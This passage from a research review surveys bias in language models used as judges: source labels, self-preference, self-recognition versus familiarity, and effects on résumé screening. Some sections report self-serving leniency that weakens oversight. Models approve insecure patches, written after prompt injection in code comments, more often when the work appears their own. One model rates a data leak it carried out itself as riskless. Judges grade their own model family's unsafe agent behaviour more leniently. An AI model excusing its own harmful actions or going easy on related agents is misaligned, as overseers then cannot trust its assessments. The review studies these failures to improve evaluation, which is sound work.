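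The follow-up also tested labels that described the author. When judging stories, Qwen3-235B favoured an "educated" author over an "uneducated" one by 74 points. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most about 6 points, and labelling a writer as Black or White had small and inconsistent effects. In the field experiment with résumés, by contrast, employers responded strongly to names associated with race. A model may disregard an explicit label more easily than a name, and developers also train models to avoid racial and gender bias, but the study did not test either explanation.

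### What happens inside the judge

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people and models how much they trusted information labelled as human-written or AI-generated. Both trusted the same content more under the human label. The researchers also examined the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The models gave denser attention to the label than to the content, especially when the label was "human". They were also less certain of their judgments under the AI label.

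People's eye movements show a related pattern. Readers in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) gave less attention to the label area when the label was "AI" than when it was "human". The resemblance does not establish a common cause, and heavy attention to a label does not prove that the label determined the verdict. Stronger evidence of the label's influence is that verdicts change when only the label changes.

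Sun et al. and Haverals and Martin both suspect that models learn the preference from people, partly through training on human ratings. This is plausible because human raters show the same preference, but neither study compared models before and after such training.

### A task where labels barely matter

Some judges are not swayed by the label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three models rate the logic of online news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. Each person saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels at all. People rated the fallacious comments at about 3.4 out of 5 when the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance, compared with 2.4 with no label and 2.5 with the AI label. Their ratings of sound comments hardly changed.

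The ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much steadier. The label had a small overall effect on them, but no difference between any two labels remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Unlike people, the models did not become more tolerant of fallacies because of the label.

Two differences could explain why models were more biased than people in the literary study and less biased here. A fallacy gives the judge something specific to look for, whereas matching a literary style leaves more room for taste. The format also differed. Nahar and colleagues showed one comment under one label, while Haverals and Martin placed a human label beside an AI label, which invites a comparison between sources. A study of people by Jakesch and colleagues, recounted in the work on face evaluation, supports the second explanation. Labelling Airbnb profiles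 as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

### Nationality

A source label can also include the author's country. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions: no label, "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

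Without labels, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and producer. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about 6 points compared with no label. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for xAI's Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

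A label can lead a judge to assess whether a view suits its author instead of assessing the argument. For example, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was labelled "a person" and 0% when the author was labelled "a person from China". Its reasoning included the claim that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

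The effect also depends on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with unlabelled ones, and slightly less with those attributed to an American. These ratings measure agreement rather than quality. A judge can disagree with a well-argued statement, so the results are more relevant to using models to assess opinions than to using them to grade work.

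### Company names

When the label names the judge itself, the judge may favour work it believes is its own, respond to the name's reputation, or both. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard these effects are to separate. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts, then voted for the best post on each topic with no labels, true labels, or one of two sets of false labels that used the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

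A good reputation for the name "Claude" and a poor one for "Gemini" can explain how the models voted on their own posts, but a general preference for one's own name cannot. Claude gave its own posts 47% of its votes without labels and 60% with true labels, which fits either explanation. But Gemini gave its own posts 45% without labels, 11% with true labels, and 51% when they were labeled "Claude". Claude gave its own posts 54% when they were labeled "ChatGPT" and only 18% when they were labeled "Gemini".

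Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 12 points out of 100, while votes moved by up to 50. A small shift in perceived quality can change a vote by putting another post first. With only ten topics and three judges, the study is too small to establish how these names affect models in general, but it shows that a test with company names cannot isolate self-preference.

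### "Your own" and "another language model"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by leaving out the names. They also had models select from text that no model had written, so phrasing could not reveal who produced a selection. Ten models received the same pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 that seemed most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times, for 300 selections in total.

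The selections still differed by producer. On average, two selections by GPT-5.5 shared roughly 11 or 12 of their 20 constraints, compared with about two for random selections. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. A judge that could not favour its own writing style could therefore still favour the kind of story material it tends to choose.

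In the first experiment, the ten models judged all 300 selections blind, three times each, scoring them from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, whether the constraints depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. So the raw gap mixes self-preference with quality, as in the studies of written answers.

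To separate them, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression like that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, which adjusts for both the judge's severity and the quality of the work. They had no human ratings, so the regression estimated each producer's quality from the scores that all the judges gave it. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. Without these two judges, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

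Such judges can appear to show self-preference when they have none. Suppose a model gives everything a 6, and other judges score its selections a point below average. The regression predicts that the model will score its own selections lower too, so when it gives them the usual 6, the regression counts the difference as favouritism.

The finding does not depend on dropping judges after seeing their scores, which can look like choosing the desired result. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and allowed self-preference to differ between them, the average was no longer significantly different from zero. But self-preference varied considerably between judges in this analysis. Some may favour their own selections and others may undervalue them, so a near-zero average does not mean that each judge is neutral.

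The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost equally when blind. They then told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", and asked for a score. Every selection appeared under both labels. The average scores were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another language model" |
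|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The rows are nearly identical partly because the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own blind scores. This experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, and the evidence on blind self-preference comes from the first experiment.

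All ten judges scored selections higher under the self label than under the other label. The next table shows each judge's raw gap in the first experiment and how much each label changed its scores from its blind scores.

| Judge | Own minus others' selections, blind | Change under "your own" | Change under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
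| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Six judges raised their scores under the self label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly rewarded the self label, while GPT-5.5 only penalised the other label. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections well below those of other models when blind, yet it had the largest gap in scores between the two labels. A judge's blind rating of its own work is evidently separate from its response to being told the work is its own.

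Unlike the blind prompt, the labelled prompts also included a sentence explaining that the selection had been made earlier for writing a story. That sentence could account for some of the change from the blind scores, such as Llama 4 Maverick's drop under both labels, but not for the gap between the two labels, because it appeared in both labelled prompts.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals by the same models, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The self label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and raised the novelty and excitement scores too. But it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 points, so the label does not simply make a judge more generous. The researchers did not test tasks with checkable answers. Based on the studies of fallacies and literary style, the effect on those tasks could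 be small or large.

### Work in the judge's own earlier turn

A prompt can also imply authorship without stating it, because text placed in the model's turn of a conversation, rather than the user's, appears to be the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rated the same work when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, in the model's own previous turn, and in the same reply as the rating. The study tested ten models on code and on actions such as forwarding an email.

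The models tended to rate work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. In one test, instructions hidden in code comments (prompt injection) led models to write insecure patches. Models were up to five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be their own. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after it had carried out the leak itself. Shifts towards harsher ratings also occurred but were five to ten times rarer.

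Higher ratings would do little harm if they rose equally for good and bad work. For code, the researchers used tests to identify which patches worked, then measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the figure was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply, mainly because it rated failing patches more leniently.

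This result is hard to explain by a lack of ability, which accounts for much of the undeserved self-preference in blind comparisons, because GPT-5 could spot its own faulty patches when it saw them in a new conversation. The position of the text doesn't fully explain it either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches placed in Sonnet's own previous turn, the figure stayed at 0.99. In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the judge had produced the work, although some bias also appeared in computer-use scenarios that the researchers had written.

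Telling a judge outright that it had written an insecure patch made little difference. Ratings under "your own", "another model's" and no statement of authorship were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues also found that explicit labels had modest effects on scores. Their shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range, and their shift for research proposals was only 2%, compared with 5% for half a point out of ten. Judgments of security flaws probably depend less on taste than judgments of story ideas do. Khullar and colleagues found much larger shifts when the conversation implied authorship.

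### Anthropic's tests of its own judges

Developers have reason to test for this bias because they use their models to check other models' behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which Claude models graded how safely an AI agent had behaved in invented tasks. In some, the agent had done something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt named either Claude or another frontier model as the source of each record of the agent's behaviour. A small Claude model that was not one of the judges had produced all the records, so leniency could not come from a judge recognising its own work.

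Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient when it believed that the agent was Claude, especially when its instructions also identified it as Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed less than 0.2 points of favouritism on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. An early version of Mythos Preview showed less than 0.1 points of favouritism, not significantly different from zero.

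These results suggest that a developer's stronger models can largely ignore such a label when they grade conduct against fairly clear standards, but they do not show that the same models would ignore it in other settings. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, scored story selections 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were labeled as its own. Anthropic's label also names a family of models, so its effect could reflect a preference for the family or the reputation of the name, as well as self-preference.

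### When a source is good evidence

It is sometimes reasonable for a judge to consider who produced the work. People reasonably give more weight to a doctor than to a stranger on a medical question, and a judge that ignored such information could be less accurate. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) reviews research on advice-taking, including how the effort of checking a claim affects people's reliance on others. The value of knowing the source depends on how much the judge can check for itself.

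Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise. Write the odds that a claim is correct as the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is not. If a check is equally reliable whatever the source, then

odds after checking = odds given the source × strength of the check

Suppose experts are right 90% of the time on some question and unknown sources 60%. A judge that cannot check a claim should be 30 percentage points more confident in it if it comes from an expert. Now suppose the judge can run a check that 99% of correct claims pass and only 1% of incorrect ones do. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by 99, and those odds start at 9 to 1 for the expert and 1.5 to 1 for the unknown source. Confidence therefore rises to 99.9% for the expert and 99.3% for the unknown source, a difference of about half a percentage point.

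A source label is therefore reasonable evidence for claims that the judge cannot check, such as a report of an event or a figure from an unpublished experiment, if the label is trustworthy. For correctness, GPT-4o's preference for factual explanations attributed to experts is the most defensible label effect in these studies. But the prompt also asked about clarity, and an expert label is no reason to find the same explanation clearer.

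The argument fails when the task is to grade the text itself. A judge can check directly whether a lipogram contains the letter "e" or a patch passes its tests, and the answer does not depend on who wrote it. For qualities that are harder to judge, such as literary merit, a label could improve an uncertain judge's guesses if human stories were better on average. But the judge would then mark down a good AI story because other AI stories are worse, much as an employer might judge an applicant by the average of a group.

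The data do not support that defence. When the 13 models in the literary study saw no labels, they chose the AI version half the time, so their own choices showed no difference in quality to justify the shift. The self label is even harder to defend. All ten judges in the story experiment gave higher scores to stories labelled "your own" than to those labelled "another language model", but ten models cannot all be better than the average of the other nine.

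Labels cause an additional problem in benchmarks, which are meant to measure how good each producer is. If a judge raises a model's score because of its good reputation, the score partly reflects that reputation and then strengthens it. Even an accurate belief about the producer would be counted twice. This is a good reason to hide names from a judge that ranks models, even when the names carry real information.

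### Why a judge can favour people and itself

A language model's preference for human work is compatible with a preference for its own work, because the experiments compared different labels. Haverals and Martin compared a human label with an AI label. Chae and colleagues compared a self label with another language model's label, with no human label. A judge that ranks human work first, its own second and other models' third would produce both results.

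The larger literary study offers some support for this order. Its 14 models also judged their own versions, under labels that correctly named them as the AI author, and every model still favoured the human label on average across all producers. A direct test would show the same judge the same text under all three labels. Germani and Spitale used all three, but they measured agreement with statements, and three of their four models agreed slightly less with a statement when told they had written it than when it had no label. The proposed order may therefore hold for judgments of quality but not for opinions, where a model may be more cautious about a view attributed to it.

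## Recognising one's own text, or only finding it familiar

When a judge sees no source label, it can favour its own work only if something in the text sets that work apart. Researchers have proposed two explanations. In the first, the judge recognises the text as its own and favours it for that reason. In the second, the judge favours any text that it finds unsurprising, whoever wrote it, and its own text usually qualifies. In simplified form, the score a judge gives to a text is

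score = Q + r × R − c × log(perplexity)

Here Q is the quality of the text, and R is 1 if the judge takes the text to be its own and 0 if not. The number r is the bonus for recognised authorship, and c sets the bonus for familiarity. The recognition explanation needs a positive r, and the familiarity explanation needs a positive c. Both could be positive, but each explanation on its own makes different predictions:

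| Situation | Recognition alone | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Another producer's text has low perplexity | No bonus, unless the judge mistakes the text for its own | The same bonus as the judge's own text at that perplexity |
| Training makes the judge better at recognising itself | Self-preference grows | Self-preference stays the same, unless the training also changes what the judge finds familiar |

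Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate because low perplexity is a clue to authorship. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses perplexity as the baseline for a classifier that identifies a model's own text from the model's internal activity. A judge could therefore use familiarity to recognise its own text.

### The news summaries behind the recognition explanation

Panickssery and colleagues were the first to test whether self-recognition drives self-preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from XSUM, which has one-sentence summaries, and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, which has three or four short highlights per article. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In one test they asked it to identify its own summary, and in another to choose the one it preferred.

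GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance. All three found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could distinguish only those. The models did worse when shown a single summary and asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 showed any real ability on this version of the task, and it usually answered no, even when the summary was its own.

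The researchers next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, and report that both reached over 90% accuracy. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and two more to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. The table shows the average probability that GPT-3.5 gave its own summary when asked which one it had written (recognition) and which one it preferred (preference), where chance is 0.50.

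| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN, recognition | CNN, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick its own summary (CNN) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary (CNN) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels (CNN) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

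Across all the trained copies, recognition and preference rose and fell together in a roughly linear relationship. The effect also carried over from one news collection to the other. Llama 2's results were less orderly. After training on 500 articles, its average recognition scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.79, depending on the collections used for training and testing.

Panickssery and colleagues point out that the control copies fit the same line, and take this as a sign that the training procedure did not distort the relationship. But the controls also suggest that the line could come from the similarity of the two questions, which have almost the same wording and both ask for a "1" or a "2". The copy trained to pick the longer CNN summary gave its own summary a probability below 0.2 on both questions, probably because it was still choosing by length. A copy trained to say which summary it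 wrote may likewise keep answering that question when asked which it prefers. The two scores would then match even if recognition had no effect on preference.

The researchers also swapped the source labels, which requires no training. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 under correct labels to 0.32 under swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Both models now favoured the summary labelled as their own, so a label can evidently reverse a preference. On CNN/DailyMail, however, GPT-4's preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, because something in its longer summaries outweighed the label. Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset.

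### What the correlation cannot prove

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not establish that recognition causes preference. A third property could produce both. If a judge rates unsurprising text more highly and is also more likely to label it as its own, recognition and preference will be correlated even though neither causes the other.

Preference could also influence recognition, since a model that rates itself a good writer may identify whichever summary looks better as its own. The researchers ruled out only one version of this explanation, in which training improved the models' summaries and so made them easier to identify. They found that judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training.

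The study had no independent measure of quality either, and the re-analysis with substitute summaries casts doubt on whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured themselves unfairly. Panickssery and colleagues proposed rewording a judge's text to make it harder to recognise, a more direct test that Mahbub and Feng later carried out.

### A direction for authorship inside Llama 3

A model could pass a recognition test by noticing length or polish, without representing authorship. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for a representation of authorship in the chat version of Llama 3 8B. (The second author is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery of the summary study.) The researchers used the same two news collections, a set of tasks based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of documents such as the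 EU's AI Act, with at least 1,000 texts of each kind.

Length was an important clue. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model largely lost its ability to tell its own text from other models' text, but it could still tell its own text from human text. When it saw one text at a time, it separated its own from human text with 66% accuracy on the document continuations, 61% and 57% on the news summaries, and 52%, no better than chance, on the Wikipedia tasks. The base version of the model stayed near 50% throughout. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat version learned during chat training what its own writing looks like.

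The model did not seem to use perplexity to recognise its text. Its own document continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so it could have identified its own text almost every time by picking the less surprising one. But its answers barely correlated with perplexity on these texts (−0.04), and the correlation did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison. This is evidence against the idea that recognition is only familiarity, at least in this model.

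To find the representation, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They used 290 pairs of texts in which the model had correctly claimed to have written one and denied writing the other. They then subtracted the average activations for the denied texts from those for the claimed texts, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding this direction at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim every text in a test set, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Removing the direction at layer 16 reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the direction only while the model processed one of two texts could also change which one it claimed.

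The direction therefore causally affects what the model says about authorship, but it may not represent authorship alone. The texts that matched it best were cheerful and conversational, while those that matched its opposite were unpleasant or technical. Llama 3 may partly be detecting the style of a chat assistant, which would explain why it could separate its text from human text but not from other assistants' text. Ackerman and Panickssery also did not ask the model which text was better. To test the recognition explanation directly, researchers could add and remove this direction while the model rates quality.

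### Low perplexity and high marks

Wataoka and colleagues developed the familiarity explanation using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. The replies came from many models, including the eight that served as judges. People's votes were the reference against which the judges' verdicts were compared.

GPT-4 had the largest bias. Its choice matched people's in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its own reply, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other model's. The study measures bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 0.520 for GPT-4. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open chat models, also clearly favoured their own replies, while three other judges slightly underrated theirs.

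The researchers could calculate perplexity for the six open judges. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies, then compared each judge's choices with people's choices in the same group. Four of the six favoured the less surprising reply more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four chose their own replies about as often as they chose other models' replies. Both results fit the familiarity explanation, which predicts a positive c and an r near zero.

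The evidence is weakest for GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 favours replies that follow its own policies, such as stating its limits before it answers. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were. But the conversations contained no replies from those models, so they could not check whether authorship made any further difference.

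One of the four judges, the 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, also fits the explanation poorly. It had lower perplexity on its own replies and favoured low perplexity more than people did, yet it slightly underrated its own replies. Favouring familiar text therefore does not always produce self-preference. The study also measured perplexity without manipulating it, so conventional phrasing or a well-known topic could both lower a reply's perplexity and raise its score.

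### Most later tests find little self-recognition

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, they should be able to pick it out. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using questions modelled on banks' security questions. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions meant to draw out answers they could identify as their own. All ten then answered a sample of these questions without being told the purpose. The researchers removed any answers that named a model or developer, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

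Davidson and colleagues conclude that models asked to pick out their own answer were choosing the best one, whoever wrote it. Models of all kinds tended to claim stronger models' answers as their own, in an order much like that of public leaderboards, and the pattern was much the same when they were asked which answer they preferred. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but that alone does not show good self-recognition, because GPT-3.5 picked its own answer over Claude's only 30% of the time.

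This finding supports the reverse explanation of the earlier correlation. A strong model that picks the best answer as its own will often be right, so it will seem both to recognise its own text and to favour it. Some models may still genuinely recognise their own text, since a few exceeded 90% accuracy on certain questions. In those cases the answers often contained an obvious clue, such as a typical opening, a refusal or unusual formatting.

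Newer models did no better. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. When the models had to pick which of the ten wrote each text, they were right 10% to 11% of the time; random guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing to these two families.

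The models also had to say whether they had written each text. Answering "no" every time would be 90% accurate, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. They failed partly because they were reluctant to claim authorship. GPT-5, for instance, reasoned that it should not claim a text without being certain. In another case, it ruled out "gpt-5" as the author because it believed that no such model had been released. Models can therefore fail these tests because they are cautious or do not know their own names. The tests also cannot rule out that authorship affects the models in a weaker way that they do not report.

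The tests also differ in difficulty. Telling one's own text from a human's is easier than telling it from another assistant's, and comparing two texts is easier than judging one. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an earlier test by Laine and colleagues in which the prompt's wording also affected whether larger models recognised their own continuations of a text.

A model may also have better clues that it wrote a text within the original conversation than when it acts as a separate judge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can check text in their own turn against their earlier internal activity, and suggests that self-recognition might work this way. A judge that sees the text in a new conversation has no earlier activity to check it against.

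### Testing the two explanations together

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on the same judgments, made by nine open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss families. They measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism, and 1.5 means the judge makes this error 50% more often with its own work.

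To test familiarity, they calculated the ratio for the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, then calculated one ratio for the outputs it correctly identified as its own and another for those of its own that it did not.

| Task | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own outputs, claimed | Own outputs, disowned |
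|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

In programming, familiarity does not seem to fully explain judges' favouritism towards their own code. Even among the least surprising quarter of outputs, judges were about 48% more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 10% to 161%. The comparison is also coarse, because most of a judge's own outputs fall into that quarter and may still be more familiar than the other outputs there. In the other two tasks, little or no favouritism remained in that quarter.

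In programming, judges were lenient towards their own code when they claimed it as theirs and strict when they did not. Pombal and colleagues read this as support for the link that Panickssery and colleagues found. But a judge that misses a bug may both pass the code and claim it, because the code looks like good work. Davidson and colleagues found this pattern, and it would produce the same ratios even if recognition caused no leniency. It would help to check how judges treat other models' code that they wrongly claim. If believing it wrote the code makes a judge lenient, the judge should be lenient towards that code too, even when the code is unfamiliar.

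The split also varies by task. In medical advice, judges showed almost no favouritism even towards outputs they claimed as their own, and were strict only with those they disowned. In instruction following, the two ratios are too close to establish a difference.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, this bias fell by about 8%. If recognition caused the bias, revealing the producer should have strengthened it, unless the judges could already identify their own answers. But a model's name doesn't reliably tell a judge which answer is its own. GPT-5, for example, expressed doubt that it existed. For story selections, the plain label "your own" did raise scores.

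The familiarity explanation also has a difficulty. In the blind story experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges showed no overall self-preference, even though each model's selections followed a characteristic pattern.

### Résumés written by the model that screens them

Self-preference has practical consequences when applicants and employers use the same model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were widely used. They removed the opening summary, where applicants describe their experience and goals, and asked each of nine models to write a new one from the rest of the résumé, at a length typical of the human summaries. Each model then chose between its own summary and one written by the human or another model, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

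The study reports bias as the probability that the judge chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other. When GPT-4o judged its summaries against human ones, the bias was 98 percentage points, so it chose its own about 99% of the time.

The researchers controlled for quality in two ways. First, they used a regression to compare the two summaries in each pair, adjusting for measurable features such as length, word choice, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the bias against human summaries was still between 67 and 82 points for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. A model with an 82-point bias chooses its own summary about 91% of the time. The bias was much smaller for Mistral 7B (28 points) and Llama 3.2 3B (12 points), and absent for Llama 3.2 1B.

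In the second control, 18 human annotators each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even when the annotators considered the human summary better. This is stronger evidence than the regression, whose features describe style more than quality, since a summary can have a professional tone and still say little about the applicant.

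When both summaries came from models, the results were mixed. These are the biases after the regression adjustment:

| Judge | Rival | Bias towards own summary, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +12.0 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −3.4 |

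None of the three judges showed a statistically significant bias against another model when the annotators' choices were the reference. But the samples were small. Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a confidence interval from −22 to 47.

The preference over human summaries may therefore have little to do with whether the judge wrote the other summary. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own summaries over human ones but favoured DeepSeek's over its own, so it may favour polished AI prose from any source. The study did not have judges compare a human summary with another model's, which would have tested this directly. A preference that extends to other models' text fits familiarity better than self-recognition. Xu, Li and Jiang attribute the bias to self-recognition, but their argument relies on earlier studies, such as Panickssery and colleagues'.

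The bias also appeared when models only polished the human summary instead of writing a new one, which is probably closer to the way many applicants use them. After the regression adjustment, it ranged from 47 to 69 points for the same six models.

Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. In each round, they entered five applicants twice, once with the human summary and once with one the judge wrote, and the judge picked four of the ten résumés. They report that applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car industry.

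These percentages appear to be differences between the AI and human shares of the shortlist. If so, a 60-point difference means that the AI versions took 80% of the places and the human versions 20%, which is a larger advantage than being "60% more likely" to be shortlisted. The simulation held the applicants' qualifications constant but did not adjust for how well the summaries were written, so some of the advantage may reflect better writing. The judge's own model also wrote half the résumés. Its advantage might be smaller if applicants used many different models, but people who wrote without AI could still lose out.

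### Which explanation fits which judges

Familiarity better explains self-preference in the older open chat models. Four of the six that Wataoka and colleagues measured favoured unsurprising text regardless of who produced it, and whether the model had written the text itself made little further difference. For judges that compare AI text with human text, as in the hiring study, a general preference for the style of chat assistants is more plausible than self-recognition. Llama 3 8B can distinguish its own text from a human's, but not reliably from another assistant's.

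Newer open models that judge code are the best candidates for recognising their own output, because some favouritism remains at low perplexity and is strongest when the judge identifies the code as its own. It is still unclear whether this identification causes the leniency or whether both result from the judge missing the bug.

It is unclear whether closed models recognise their own text or only find it familiar, because outside researchers usually cannot calculate these models' perplexity. GPT-4 may recognise its own text, since it could identify its own summaries fairly well. Recognition is less likely for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which performed near chance when naming the producer, unless they respond to clues that they do not report.

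If a judge prefers its own text because it is familiar, that familiarity probably involves more than low perplexity. The judge may have learned to treat a certain order of argument, a cautious opening or a way of structuring code as a sign of quality. It would then also favour text by another model that writes the same way, even if it never mistook that text for its own.

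## Watermarks and habits of style

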